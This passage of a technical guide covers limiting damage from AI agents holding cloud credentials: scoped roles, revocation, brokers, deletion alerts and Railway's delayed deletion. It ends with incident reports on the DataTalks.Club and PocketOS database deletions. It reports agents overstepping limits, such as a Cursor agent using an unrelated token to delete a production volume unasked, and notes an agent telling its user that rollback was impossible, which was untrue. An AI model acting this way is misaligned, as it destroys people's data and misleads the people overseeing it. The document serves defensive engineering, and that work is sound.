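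A slightly broader role gives a much worse result. Suppose the shop's engineers, tired of permission errors, also let the apply role delete any server. Twelve of the 38 resources are the servers that run the shop's website. If AWS refuses to delete one resource, Terraform still deletes others that don't depend on it. AWS therefore blocks the deletion of orders-prod, which keeps the existing orders safe, but Terraform deletes the 12 servers and customers can't place new orders.

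Terraform doesn't reverse completed deletions, and a second attempt would need a new plan with 26 deletions. To repair the damage, an engineer has to run the next plan from the production folder, where it will show "12 to add". Applying that plan creates 12 new servers but doesn't restore files that existed only on the old ones.

The plan therefore still needs a policy check even when the agent's credential is scoped, because AWS evaluates each request separately and has no rule that one deletion is normal and 38 are suspicious. The policy check can reject all 38 deletions as a group before the first one happens.

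### Why a short lifetime doesn't limit the damage

A short lifetime protects against someone finding the credential later. Suppose the pipeline accidentally prints its credential in a log, and an attacker reads the log the next day. A permanent key would still work, but a credential that lasted 15 minutes would have expired.

But even the shortest AWS session lasts 15 minutes. An agent that sends one request per second can send 900 in that time, and deleting orders-prod takes only one. Expiry also doesn't cancel a deletion that AWS has already accepted.

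If the shop could have only one of the two limits, a permanent key that can delete only orders-staging would be safer against an agent's mistake than an administrator's key that lasts 15 minutes. But AWS policies identify databases by name, so the permanent key would become dangerous if the shop later gave the name orders-staging to a database that matters.

Very short lifetimes also cause failures. If a credential expires partway through a long Terraform apply, AWS refuses the remaining requests, leaving the change incomplete. The session needs to last longer than the longest apply the team expects.

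Microsoft warns about temporary access with no expiry mechanism, which becomes permanent in practice. An engineer who edits a policy to give an agent the apply role "for this afternoon" has to remember to change it back, whereas a credential with a built-in expiry stops working without anyone having to revoke it.

### Revoking a credential

An engineer who notices an agent deleting the wrong things can cut off its access by removing the permissions of its temporary credential. AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* explains that nobody can revoke the credential itself after STS has issued it, but removing its permissions has the same effect because AWS checks them on every request.

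The AWS web console has a button for this, "Revoke active sessions". According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, the button attaches a policy that denies all access to anyone who assumed the role before the click or within about 30 seconds after it. The extra 30 seconds allow time for the policy to spread through AWS's systems. However, AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* says that policy updates may take a few minutes to take effect.

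If the engineer presses the button at 14:00:00 and the agent assumes the role again at 14:01:00, the new session works normally. The engineer must also stop the agent from assuming the role, for example by changing the trust policy. The button ends everyone's sessions under that role, so colleagues who share it with the agent have their work stopped too. AWS describes in a security blog post how administrators can block only one user's sessions, but giving each agent its own role avoids the problem.

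How long a credential keeps working after it is deleted varies a lot by type. The security company Aikido deleted Google API keys and kept trying to use them, and they could still work for up to 23 minutes. A newer type of key for Google's Gemini models stopped after about a minute, and keys for service accounts, which are identities for programs, stopped after about 5 seconds. Aikido reported the delay to Google, which closed the report as "won't fix". Aikido sells security products, but others can easily repeat the measurement.

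Revocation can interrupt a long series of deletions, but it is too slow to stop a single deletion. Microsoft recommends that teams test revocation as they would any other feature, by disabling the agent's identity and replacing its credentials. Teams that do this also learn how long revocation takes with their own provider.

### Credential brokers

A pipeline that holds the apply role is already a simple broker, because the agent proposes a change and the pipeline calls the provider. Several 2026 papers propose more general brokers that also handle direct calls to the provider.

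He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, describe a broker that makes a call only if the request comes with a signed certificate. The certificate states the operation, the target and the parameters that another component has approved. For the shop it might state that the agent may delete orders-staging and must take a final snapshot. The broker then goes through these steps:

1. It checks the signature and the expiry time, and whether the request matches the certificate exactly.
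2. It checks that nobody has changed the policy or revoked outstanding certificates since the approval.
3. It compares the current state of the target with its state at the time of approval.
4. It marks the certificate as used, so that nobody can present it again.
5. It obtains a 15-minute AWS credential limited to this operation and target, makes the call and records the outcome.

If the provider's policies cannot express one of the limits, such as a particular network port, the request must pass through a proxy that inspects it. If that isn't possible either, the broker refuses the request.

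He and Yu built a prototype for AWS and Kubernetes and sent it nine kinds of invalid or badly timed request, 1,000 of each, all of which it rejected. It added about 137 milliseconds to a typical AWS firewall change, which hardly matters for this kind of work. (For the part of this delay spent obtaining the AWS credential, the paper gives 105 milliseconds in the text but 47 in the tables.) When someone revoked all outstanding certificates, the broker stopped accepting them within 5.2 seconds. This only affects certificates the broker has yet to act on, and an AWS credential it has already obtained remains valid until it expires.

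These results show that the program follows its own rules, but they provide little evidence about whether an agent could get around it. None of the nine scenarios included a direct call to AWS with another credential, and in their formal security argument, He and Yu assume that the agent has no such credential and that the provider rejects everyone except the broker. The performance tests used firewall changes and Kubernetes updates, not database deletions. He and Yu simulated some of the faults, such as network failures, instead of causing them in live systems.

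The broker also depends on whoever issues the certificates. If the issuer wrongly approves the deletion of orders-prod, the broker will carry it out. A companion paper, *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026), proposes scoring each request as a weighted sum of five risks: blast radius, added privileges, data sensitivity, irreversibility and uncertainty. Higher scores lead to stricter checks, including human approval. Deleting orders-staging would score low on blast radius and high on irreversibility, so the result depends heavily on the weights, which a team is supposed to tune by replaying past incidents. He and Yu tested a prototype on 500 labelled requests and call the measurements preliminary.

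*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) examines a narrower idea. A vault stores the credentials, and the agent sees only the names of the services it can use. When the agent's code calls GitHub, for instance, a trusted component adds the GitHub credential after the request has left the agent's environment, and only if the destination is GitHub. The agent cannot paste a key into a log or send it to an attacker, because it never has the key.

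The researchers work for Corvic AI and tested their own company's vault. They ran 16 probes with two connected services, and all 16 gave the expected result. A call to GitHub succeeded, while searches of the environment's variables and 12 common storage locations found no credential. Three websites that echo whatever they receive didn't get the credential either. The connection to the second service, a source of economic data, failed because a configuration error made the vault send the key in the wrong part of the request.

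Every probe was read-only, so the study doesn't test what an agent could destroy. Kenney and colleagues say clearly that the vault does little to limit such damage. With the vault, their risk scores, which are judgements rather than measurements, fall from 25 to 4 for a secret pasted into a prompt but only from 20 to 15 for a connection with too many permissions. An agent allowed to delete orders-prod through the vault can do so without seeing the key.

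### Permissions that grow and shrink with the task

A fixed role has to cover everything an agent might need, which is usually more than it needs at any moment. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes a system in which an agent starts with few permissions and borrows more. The owner sets the most the agent can ever borrow, and a separate ceiling forbids certain operations and combinations outright.

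Each permission an agent borrows uses up part of its budget every minute. In one example, the base rate is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The rate rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination, such as having read untrusted text and private data while also being able to publish something. The agent can see the rates, and its budget refills slowly. When the budget runs out, the system withdraws every permission the agent has borrowed.

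In one scenario, a coding agent repairs a failed build. It borrows read access first, adds write access once it knows what to fix, and returns both as soon as it finishes. It holds write access for 6 minutes and uses 93 units in total. Borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240 units. In another scenario, hidden instructions tell the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent reads eight private repositories before its budget runs out, but the ceiling stops it from publishing them.

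Parkinson and colleagues prove a limit on how much permission an agent can borrow over time, but their formula also shows why this limit helps little against deletion. In their example, an agent has a budget of 600 units that refills at 5 per minute, so it can use at most 900 units in an hour. A write permission uses at least 3 units per minute. An agent that borrows permission to delete orders-prod for one minute can delete the database while using little of its budget. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the limit applies to exposure and not to harm, and say that irreversible operations belong under the ceiling or need approval every time.

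Nobody has tested the proposal with a real agent. The figures come from a short simulation with values that the researchers picked to illustrate the idea. They don't know whether agents would respond to the prices. They have some reason to doubt agents' default behaviour, because in a 544-scenario experiment they cite, 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with unnecessary privileges more than 30% of the time. Those agents saw no prices, so the experiment didn't test whether prices would change their choices.

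### Other credentials within the agent's reach

A session policy, a boundary or an organisation policy can only narrow what one credential permits. But an agent with several credentials can do anything that at least one of them permits, so a single broad credential cancels the benefit of all the narrow ones. If the shop's agent runs on a developer's laptop where an administrator's key is stored, it can use that key to make changes that its narrow apply role doesn't permit.

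Microsoft recommends analysing an agent's permissions in total, because the agent's connections, for example to a mailbox, shared documents, support tickets and source code, may each look harmless but together allow actions that nobody approved as a whole. On a laptop, that analysis would include every key in a configuration file or environment variable, since agents have searched those places when a request failed.

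An agent can also use one credential to create another. Teams often let Terraform create roles because a new server may need one. An agent with that permission could create a role that can delete orders-prod, then use that role. AWS gives the example of an employee, Zhang, who is allowed to create users but not to access storage. Because Zhang can create a user with storage access, AWS concludes that his manager is effectively trusting him with that access too.

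Permissions boundaries solve this problem. Zhang's manager lets him create users only if he attaches a particular boundary to them, and he can't edit or remove that boundary. When he forgets to attach it, his request to AWS fails. The shop could set the same rules for its apply role, using a boundary that excludes every operation on orders-prod.

### Tokens that nobody can narrow

AWS lets a team limit a credential to one operation on one database. Other providers may offer only a few broad types of token, and a broad token was part of the PocketOS deletion. Parkinson and colleagues describe a classic GitHub token that covers every repository its user can access, even if the agent needs to read only one. GitHub's newer fine-grained tokens can limit the agent to reading that one. If the shop's agent has a classic token for editing the Terraform files, it may also be able to edit the repository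 that contains the pipeline's policy check.

If a provider offers only broad tokens, a team can keep the token in a broker that rejects unwanted requests. The provider will still accept any request the token allows, so the limit depends on the broker's rules and on the token staying secret.

### Harmful use of a permitted operation

The apply role lets the pipeline delete orders-staging, and AWS will allow this even if another team began using the database yesterday. The policy allows the deletion with or without a final snapshot, so an agent can skip it. He and Yu's proxy could enforce the snapshot because it reads each request's parameters. It couldn't detect the other team's use of the database unless that use appeared in the data it compares.

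An agent that works in production will have some permissions that can cause damage. To resize the orders-prod database, for example, it needs permission to modify that database, and in AWS the same permission lets it turn off deletion protection. Narrow scope limits a mistake to the resources the task involves, but a reviewer still has to read the plan when those resources include the company's most important database.

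### The work of keeping permissions narrow

The shop's apply role won't work for the next task. If the engineer later wants to remove the staging test server, someone must write a new policy, and the apply will stop partway if that policy omits a needed permission. The obvious shortcut is a wildcard such as "orders-*", but that also covers orders-prod.

According to Microsoft, agents usually end up with too much access in one of two ways. A team gives an agent a read-only role, then wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants broader access than necessary instead of redesigning the role. Or the team assigns an administrator role to get a trial running and never revisits it. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows in which 99.8% had more privileges than they needed, although most of those workflows didn't involve agents.

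The pipeline can do some of this work. The shop's policy check already uses a list of databases that a person has approved for deletion. The pipeline could turn that list into a session policy each time it assumes a general apply role, so nobody has to write a new role for each change. The agent must not be able to edit the list, and no one but the pipeline must be able to assume the general role.

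A simpler option is to put staging and production in separate AWS accounts. A role in the staging account has no access to production unless someone grants it, so even a broad staging role could delete only test resources. For an agent removing orders-staging, this would give most of the protection of the narrow policy, and the shop would have much less policy to write. It would still need narrow policies for any agent that works in the production account.

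## What alerts on destructive calls can do, and how much time they have

An agent whose credential allows it to delete orders-prod can do so by mistake if it picks the wrong name. An alert can notify an engineer only after AWS has accepted the call, so its value depends mostly on whether someone can still undo the deletion.

### How a deletion becomes a message

An alert on AWS involves these steps:

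1. The agent sends its request, and the database service accepts or refuses it.
2. The database service reports the request to CloudTrail, AWS's audit log.
3. CloudTrail writes the record to a log file and also sends it to EventBridge, a service that passes events to other programs.
4. A rule in EventBridge compares the event with a pattern.
5. If they match, EventBridge starts a program that sends a message to a phone or chat channel.
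6. A person reads the message, works out what happened and acts.

The shop's pattern could look like this:

```json
{
  "source": ["aws.rds"],
  "detail-type": ["AWS API Call via CloudTrail"],
  "detail": {
    "eventSource": ["rds.amazonaws.com"],
    "eventName": ["DeleteDBInstance"],
    "requestParameters": {
      "dBInstanceIdentifier": ["orders-prod"]
    }
  }
}
```

The pattern doesn't check whether the call succeeded. AWS says these events represent requests, so the rule should also match attempts that AWS refused. Those can be the shop's most useful alerts, because if the narrow apply role blocks an agent's attempt to delete orders-prod, the engineer learns of it while the database still exists.

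The rule works only if the shop has created a trail, the setting that makes CloudTrail keep and deliver its records. The rule also covers only one AWS region (a geographical group of data centres), so the shop needs a copy of it in every region where an agent could delete something. Even then, some calls may not trigger an alert, because AWS says its services deliver events to CloudTrail on a "best effort" basis.

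### How long each step takes

Many monitoring tools use the slower method of reading CloudTrail's log files. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* gives an average of about 5 minutes between a call and the delivery of its record, but AWS does not guarantee this time.

Cox (2023), in *How fast is CloudTrail today?*, measured CloudTrail's delay in the accounts of his company, Tracebit, which sells intrusion alerts. The average was about two and a half minutes, and 99% of records arrived within just over five minutes. Fewer than 1 in 3,000 took longer than 10 minutes, but the slowest took more than 16 hours. Cox found nothing unusual about the calls whose records were hours late.

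The delay also depended on how busy a region was. In the busiest region the average was 2 minutes 44 seconds, while in a very quiet one nearly every record took five minutes. Cox attributes this to a five-minute timer that starts with the first call, with CloudTrail writing everything it has collected when the timer runs out. If so, a lone deletion in a quiet account would wait the full five minutes. These are one company's figures from 2023, but anyone with a trail can repeat the measurement.

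The monitoring tool adds its own delay. A customer of Panther, a company that sells such a tool, reported about 15 minutes between a call and the alert. Panther replied that it could not reduce CloudTrail's part of the delay.

EventBridge is much faster. AWS's *Amazon EventBridge FAQs* gives a typical delay of about half a second. However, AWS's *Amazon EventBridge announces up to 94% improvement in end-to-end latency* (2024) defines "end-to-end" as the time from when EventBridge receives an event to when it first tries to pass it on, which leaves out the time CloudTrail needs beforehand. For the whole route, AWS's *Enhancing multi-account activity monitoring with event-driven architectures* describes delivery only as "close to real-time". A few seconds is a reasonable guess, but the shop should test it by deleting something harmless.

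Delays on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, vary in the same way. Microsoft says its monitoring service takes in log data in less than 10 seconds on average. But Lucidity, a cloud software vendor, says activity logs, which record changes to Azure resources, are normally delayed by up to 20 minutes. A spike in events can also delay alerts. In April 2022, one overloaded the machines that handle activity log alerts, and Microsoft (2022) warned customers that their notifications might be late.

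People are slower than any of this software. AWS's *Detect Adversary Behavior in Milliseconds with CrowdStrike and Amazon EventBridge* cites a rule of thumb that gives security teams one minute to detect an attack, ten minutes to understand it and an hour to contain it. The post promotes a security product, and the rule is a target for people whose job is to watch alerts. An engineer who is asleep or in a meeting will take longer.

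### Deletions that CloudTrail doesn't log by default

By default, CloudTrail captures management events, which are calls that create, change or delete resources such as servers and databases, according to AWS's security recommendation *WKLD.07*. A request to delete orders-prod is a management event.

Data events are operations on what a resource contains, such as deleting a file from a storage bucket or an item from a table in DynamoDB, another AWS database. AWS's *Logging data events* says that trails don't log these by default and that logging them costs extra. EventBridge receives only the data events that a trail logs. If the shop keeps product photos in a bucket, an agent could delete every photo without triggering an alert, even though deleting the bucket would trigger one.

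The shop can cut logging costs by recording only certain calls, such as `DeleteObject` on the photo bucket. It should also turn on logging for calls through AWS's managed MCP servers, which are data events too.

Google Cloud also separates administrative logs from data logs. Its Admin Activity logs are on by default and nobody can turn them off, according to Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs*. This is safer than a trail on AWS, which a customer has to create and an agent with enough access could switch off. But Data Access logs are off by default for everything except BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*. The security company Trend Micro lists the deletion of stored files among the operations that only these logs record. On either cloud, then, a team that keeps the default settings would get no alert when an agent empties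 a bucket.

Commands sent straight to a database are harder to catch. If an agent logs in to orders-prod and runs `DROP TABLE orders`, it doesn't call AWS's API, so CloudTrail doesn't record the command. AWS's console still shows the database as healthy. To get an alert, the shop would have to turn on logging inside the database and watch that log as well.

### An immediate deletion, minute by minute

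Suppose the agent deletes orders-prod at 14:00 on a Friday, skips the final snapshot and doesn't keep the automated backups. In the table, we assume an EventBridge alert takes 5 seconds and a log-file alert takes the 15 minutes Panther's customer reported. We also assume the engineer opens the message after 2 minutes and needs another 10 to understand it.

| Event | Alert through EventBridge | Alert from log files |
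|---|---|---|
| AWS accepts the deletion | 14:00:00 | 14:00:00 |
| Message reaches the engineer's phone | 14:00:05 | 14:15:00 |
| Engineer opens it | 14:02:05 | 14:17:00 |
| Engineer understands what happened | 14:12:05 | 14:27:00 |

The faster route saves about 15 minutes, but even an instant alert would come too late to save the database, because AWS doesn't let anyone cancel a deletion that has begun. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* reports that, according to PocketOS's founder, an agent deleted the company's database in 9 seconds.

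A fast alert matters more when an agent makes many deletions. If the agent deletes the 38 production resources with direct commands, one every 15 seconds, an engineer who opens the EventBridge message at 14:02:05 and immediately stops the agent saves 29 of them. If the alert relies instead on log files that arrive after five minutes and a tool that adds no delay of its own, the engineer opens the message at 14:07 and saves only 9. At one command per second, the agent would finish in under 40 seconds and the engineer would save none with either alert.

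EventBridge can also start a program that revokes the agent's access without waiting for a person. This removes the two minutes before the engineer opens the message, but not the delay in revocation itself.

### Alerts and holds

A hold stops a destructive call before it reaches the provider and waits for a person to answer. A permission prompt is a hold, and a credential broker can impose one too. An EventBridge rule can't hold a call, because it receives the event after the call.

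Railway, which hosted PocketOS's database, uses a hold in its own assistant, the Railway Agent. The assistant prepares destructive operations, but a user has to review them before they take effect, Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog. The hold doesn't cover other agents. A coding agent with a Railway token can call Railway's API directly, which is how PocketOS lost its database.

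Delayed deletion is a compromise between an alert and a hold, because the agent can continue at once and a person can still cancel the deletion until the period ends. The biggest difference between the three is what happens if nobody responds:

| Control | When the person gets the message | Result if nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Alert on an immediate deletion | After the deletion has begun | The data is gone |
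| Hold | Before the provider receives the call | The data stays, and the agent waits |
| Alert on a delayed deletion | After the call, before the data is gone | The data is gone when the period ends |

A hold is the safest of these for orders-prod, but it would be a nuisance for test databases that agents create and delete all day. Delayed deletion suits those better because it doesn't interrupt anyone.

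### Railway's 48-hour rule

Until late April 2026, Railway customers who deleted a volume (the storage that holds a database's files) in the web dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion. But when a program deleted a volume through the API, which agents mostly use, Railway removed it immediately.

Railway's API documentation warned that the deletion was permanent, but its page on volumes described the 48-hour period, and customers could easily assume that this period applied to every deletion. In the Railway forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, a customer asked for help recovering a volume deleted on 13 April. A Railway employee replied that the 48 hours covered only deletions made in the dashboard.

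After the PocketOS deletion, Railway gave API deletions the same 48 hours and announced the change in Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) on 1 May. The company had already built most of what it needed. Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, describes how the delay works for the dashboard:

1. Railway marks the volume with a deletion time 48 hours ahead.
2. It emails the administrators.
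3. It waits until someone cancels the deletion or the time runs out.
4. If someone cancels, it restores the volume. Otherwise it deletes the data permanently.

If the process fails along the way, the program clears the deletion time and reports the error, so a fault leaves the data in place. Abdelwahab's simplified code has some weak points that anyone building a similar system should check for. It deletes the volume immediately if the request doesn't ask for a delay or lacks certain information, and a signal can end the wait early. A delay protects little if the agent that requested the deletion can also skip the wait. Railway seems to prevent this, at least for customers. According to its support bot in *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, a forum thread from August 2026, nobody can shorten the 48 hours.

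The email matters as much as the delay. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a customer tried to recover the data by reattaching the volume to a service, which failed because Railway freezes volumes awaiting deletion. The support bot explained that the way to recover the data is through a link in the email to administrators. A team should therefore make sure somebody reads the administrators' mailbox.

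Because the volume is frozen, the service that uses it stops working. If the shop hosted orders-prod on Railway, customers would notice the missing database within minutes, with or without an alert. The email is more useful for data that nobody uses every day, such as an archive or the staging database behind a monthly report. Without the email, the 48 hours could pass before anyone looked.

Delayed deletion inconveniences people who meant to delete something. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a customer on the free plan couldn't set up a service again because the old volume still counted towards their storage limit. They asked for a way to force the deletion. An agent that runs into the same limit might also try to force the deletion, so the provider shouldn't offer that option through the API.

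### Deletion protection and separate backups

AWS has no general 48-hour rule for databases, so the shop has to prepare its own ways to prevent or undo a deletion. Turning off deletion protection is a separate call and a management event, so an alert on it would reach the engineer while the database still exists.

An agent can delete a production database a second after turning off its deletion protection, and then the alert on the earlier call doesn't help. The shop gains time only if the agent lacks permission to turn the protection off, or if it does something else before sending the deletion. The alert is still worth having, because few people have a good reason to turn off deletion protection in production.

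If the deletion goes ahead, the shop needs a backup that the agent couldn't delete. The shop could copy its backups every night to a separate AWS account, using a role that can add copies but not remove them, so that no credential in the main account could delete the copies. A manual snapshot in the same account isn't enough, because an administrator's key can delete it with one more request.

When a volume was deleted through the API, Railway used to remove the linked backup records too, so the backups seemed to be gone, as Abdelwahab explains. Railway restored PocketOS's data, and it keeps offsite copies of every customer's data in case of disasters such as a data centre failure. It now delays the deletion of backups as well. In sungkhum's forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one customer wrote that they had added another backup alongside Railway's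 after reading about PocketOS.

A separate backup limits the loss but doesn't eliminate it. If the shop makes its copy at 02:00 and the agent deletes orders-prod at 14:00, the shop loses 12 hours of orders. Copying more often reduces the loss, and practising a restore shows how long the website would be down.

The agent that caused the damage shouldn't be in charge of the recovery. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, points out that an agent that misunderstands the system may do more damage when it tries to repair it. His examples include a Replit agent that deleted a database and told its user that a rollback was impossible. The user tried anyway and got the data back. Vanlightly recommends preparing the means of recovery in advance and keeping them outside the agent, for example as read-only backups or stored versions that nobody can alter.

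### Too many alerts

An alert on every deletion would soon be useless to the shop, because its agents create test servers and databases for each proposed change and delete them afterwards, as they should. AWS says one of the main problems with monitoring from log files is that frequent false alarms hide real ones. Faster delivery through EventBridge doesn't reduce the number of false alarms from a broad rule.

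The following numbers are invented. In one week the shop's agents and engineers delete 400 resources, of which 6 are in production. Five of those 6 deletions are in approved plans, and the other is an agent's mistaken deletion of orders-prod. Engineers also delete 14 test resources by hand without a plan.

| The shop sends an alert for | Alerts that week | What the rule would miss |
|---|---|---|
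| Every deletion | 400 | Nothing, if someone reads them all |
| Deletions in production | 6 | Important data in a test environment |
| Deletions absent from an approved plan | 15 | Mistakes that a reviewer approved |
| Deletions that meet either condition | 20 | Approved mistakes in a test environment |
| Deletions that meet both conditions | 1 | Important test data and approved mistakes |

At two minutes per alert, reviewing everything the broadest rule flags would take more than 13 hours a week. Nobody at the shop would keep that up, and they would probably mute the channel before the alert about orders-prod arrived. Reviewing 20 alerts would take 40 minutes.

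The narrowest rule looks ideal this week only because the one mistake happens to meet both conditions. If a tired colleague approved the plan with 38 deletions, the rule would produce no alert, since every deletion would be in an approved plan. The shop could call the engineer on duty for any deletion in production and send the rest of the 20 to a chat channel that someone checks each day. AWS similarly advises sorting events early and giving some kinds priority.

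The production rule is easy to write if production has its own AWS account, because every event includes the account number. Comparing deletions with approved plans takes more work, because the pipeline has to save the list of approved deletions and a small program has to check each event against it. A simpler version sends an alert whenever anyone other than the pipeline's apply role deletes something. This catches an agent that calls AWS directly with a developer's key, but it misses a program that an agent has hidden in a configuration, because the pipeline runs that program with its own role.

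Noise can also stop alerts from being created. Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot log-based alerting policies* tells users who are missing alerts to check whether the policy has exceeded its daily limit of incidents, the records that Google opens for matching log entries. It also warns that an overly broad query creates more incidents than expected. A team that alerts on every deletion could reach the daily limit just from deletions of test servers.

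### What alerts miss

An alert on deletions won't fire when an agent makes a harmful change that deletes nothing. The agent might open orders-prod to the whole internet, or set every price in the shop to zero. It might replace a product photo with an empty file, which AWS records, if at all, as `PutObject`, the same as an ordinary upload. Delayed deletion doesn't help with these changes either. To recover wrong or overwritten data, the shop needs backups from before the change, so it has to keep backups for longer than it takes someone to notice the mistake. If the wrong prices go unnoticed for ten days and the shop keeps backups for seven, every backup contains them.

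Restoring deleted data doesn't undo the copying of it. If an attacker uses prompt injection to make an agent send customers' addresses to another website and then delete the database, the shop can restore the database, but the attacker still has the addresses. CloudTrail doesn't log data events by default, and these include reading files from a bucket. If the data was copied that way, the deletion may be the first thing anyone notices.

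Even a well-chosen alert needs someone to receive it. If an agent deletes a database at 18:00 on Friday, a 48-hour recovery period ends at 18:00 on Sunday, 15 hours before an engineer returns at 09:00 on Monday. A small team without weekend cover could ask its provider for a longer period, or forbid agents to delete production resources on Fridays and weekends. It could also hold production deletions until someone approves them, so that the database stays in place if nobody answers the request over the weekend.

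## Incident reports: agents that deleted production systems

In the two best-documented cases of an agent deleting a production system, the owner noticed almost immediately but couldn't undo the deletion. The agent at DataTalks.Club used Terraform with a state file that listed the production infrastructure. The agent at PocketOS directly called the API of Railway, the company's provider, so there was no infrastructure plan to review.

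### DataTalks.Club: an old state file

DataTalks.Club offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning, and runs its course platform on AWS. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, knows Terraform well enough to teach it. He first described dropping the production database in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, written under the name alexeyondata, and later in *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview with Rootly, which sells software for handling incidents.

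Grigorev was using Claude Code to help move a second website to AWS. The agent advised him to create a separate Terraform project for the site. He added it to the course platform's project instead, because sharing a network would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. That project's single state file covered both the test and production versions of the platform.

On the evening of 26 February 2026, this happened:

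1. At about 10 p.m., Claude Code ran `terraform plan` on Grigorev's new laptop. He thought the state file was in shared storage, but it was still on his old computer. Without it, Terraform proposed to create about 100 resources, when he expected five or six.
2. Grigorev had turned off Claude Code's permission prompts, so the agent began applying the plan while he was still wondering about the number. He stopped it, but it had already created some duplicates of production resources.
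3. He told the agent to delete the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool. According to the interview, he also told it to leave production alone and to show him the list first.
4. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed the agent to it, so that it could compare the old resources with the new ones. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the new state file with the old one. Grigorev didn't notice.
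5. The agent had trouble deleting some of the duplicates and proposed `terraform destroy` instead, arguing that Terraform had created them and could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev thought this made sense and let it go ahead.
6. At about 11 p.m., Terraform deleted the course platform.

Before the agent replaced the state file, its argument would have been sound. The file it replaced listed only what Terraform had just created, so `destroy` should have removed only the duplicates. With the older file in its place, the same command covered all of production. According to the timeline in the alexeyondata post, the command ran with auto-approval, so Terraform didn't wait for anyone to read its list of deletions.

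Grigorev found out when the platform's website stopped loading. The database, the network, the load balancers and the cluster that ran the site's programs were gone. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, including 1,943,200 rows in one table.

### How Grigorev got the data back

He wasn't worried at first, because AWS made a backup every night at 2 a.m. But AWS had deleted the automated backups along with the database, as it does by default. The list of database events still showed that night's backup, but he couldn't open it.

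Grigorev's support plan didn't let him report a technical fault, so he bought a better one, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. AWS replied within 40 minutes and found a copy of the database that he couldn't see from his own account. Restoring it took about a day. While he waited, he rebuilt the network and servers with Terraform, which went fairly quickly because the configuration described them, but it couldn't recreate students' work. He expected that without AWS's hidden copy, the data from older courses would have been lost permanently.

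He began adding safeguards before the data came back:

- Claude Code may no longer run commands or write files. It can help to prepare a plan, but Grigorev reads the plan and runs the commands himself.
- The state file is now in shared storage, so that changing laptops can't leave it behind.
- The database has deletion protection in AWS and a similar setting in Terraform.
- A nightly job copies the latest backup to a storage bucket that Terraform doesn't manage.
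- Another nightly job restores the latest backup as a new database and runs a query to check that it works. It then stops the new database, which stays available as a replacement, and deletes the previous day's.

The last job needs permission to delete a database every night, so its role should cover only those copies.

Grigorev told Rootly in an interview that he had moved the new website to its own Terraform project but kept everything in one AWS account to avoid extra work. He considered a pipeline with a separate approval step excessive for one person who would only be approving his own changes. He also said that an agent should have no access to a production database, though he accepts that risk for his own small project. Plan review therefore still depends on Grigorev, who had let `destroy` run.

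### PocketOS: a token meant for domains

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, gave the most detailed account of its incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, posted on X on 25 April 2026. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April.

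The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it found that some credentials didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, which nobody had asked it to do. It needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task.

Someone at PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. Crane says he did not know it could do anything else, but Railway accepted it for every operation. The agent sent one deletion request with the ID of the volume that held the production database.

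This was overeager initiative, much like the search for other tokens in Anthropic's log. The agent also seems to have made an honest mistake in assuming that the volume belonged only to staging.

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. PocketOS restored its service from its most recent usable backup, which was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer customers no longer had an account in the restored database, although the payment service was still billing them.

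Railway later recovered the deleted data. Crane announced this on 27 April, in a message quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

### Points on which the PocketOS accounts differ

The most important disagreement is over how much data was recovered. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, says the customer has recovered all its data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported on 30 April that both Crane and Railway considered the data restored. But Techzine reported that PocketOS couldn't fully recover the most recent months. That matches Crane's first post, which he wrote before Railway's recovery, so the later accounts of a full recovery are probably right.

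The length of the outage is also uncertain. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* gives it as 30 hours, but Crane used that number for the time between the deletion and his post. By then his customers were already working with the old backup. They were without their recent data for longer: Computing reports that Railway needed two days to recover that data, and Crane's announcement came three days after the deletion.

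Crane and Railway also describe the backups differently. Crane says Railway stored them in the volume they were supposed to protect, and cites a line in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab says the backups only looked unavailable. Either way, PocketOS could not at first get to the ordinary backups or Railway's offsite copies.

Their disagreement about the token matters most for choosing controls. Crane says Railway offers no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that a token can cover a whole account, one workspace (a team's area) or one project, and that a project token can be limited to one environment. PocketOS had an account token, the broadest type. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious.

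Each of them is partly right. A project token for staging would have protected the production database, and Railway already offered one. But the three token types in Abdelwahab's list limit where a token works, not which operations it allows, so none of them would have given PocketOS the token it wanted, one that could only change domains. Railway also has a fourth method, meant for outside applications, that lets users grant more detailed permissions.

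### What the three controls would have changed

The answers in this table are reasoning, not findings. Nobody has repeated either incident with the controls in place.

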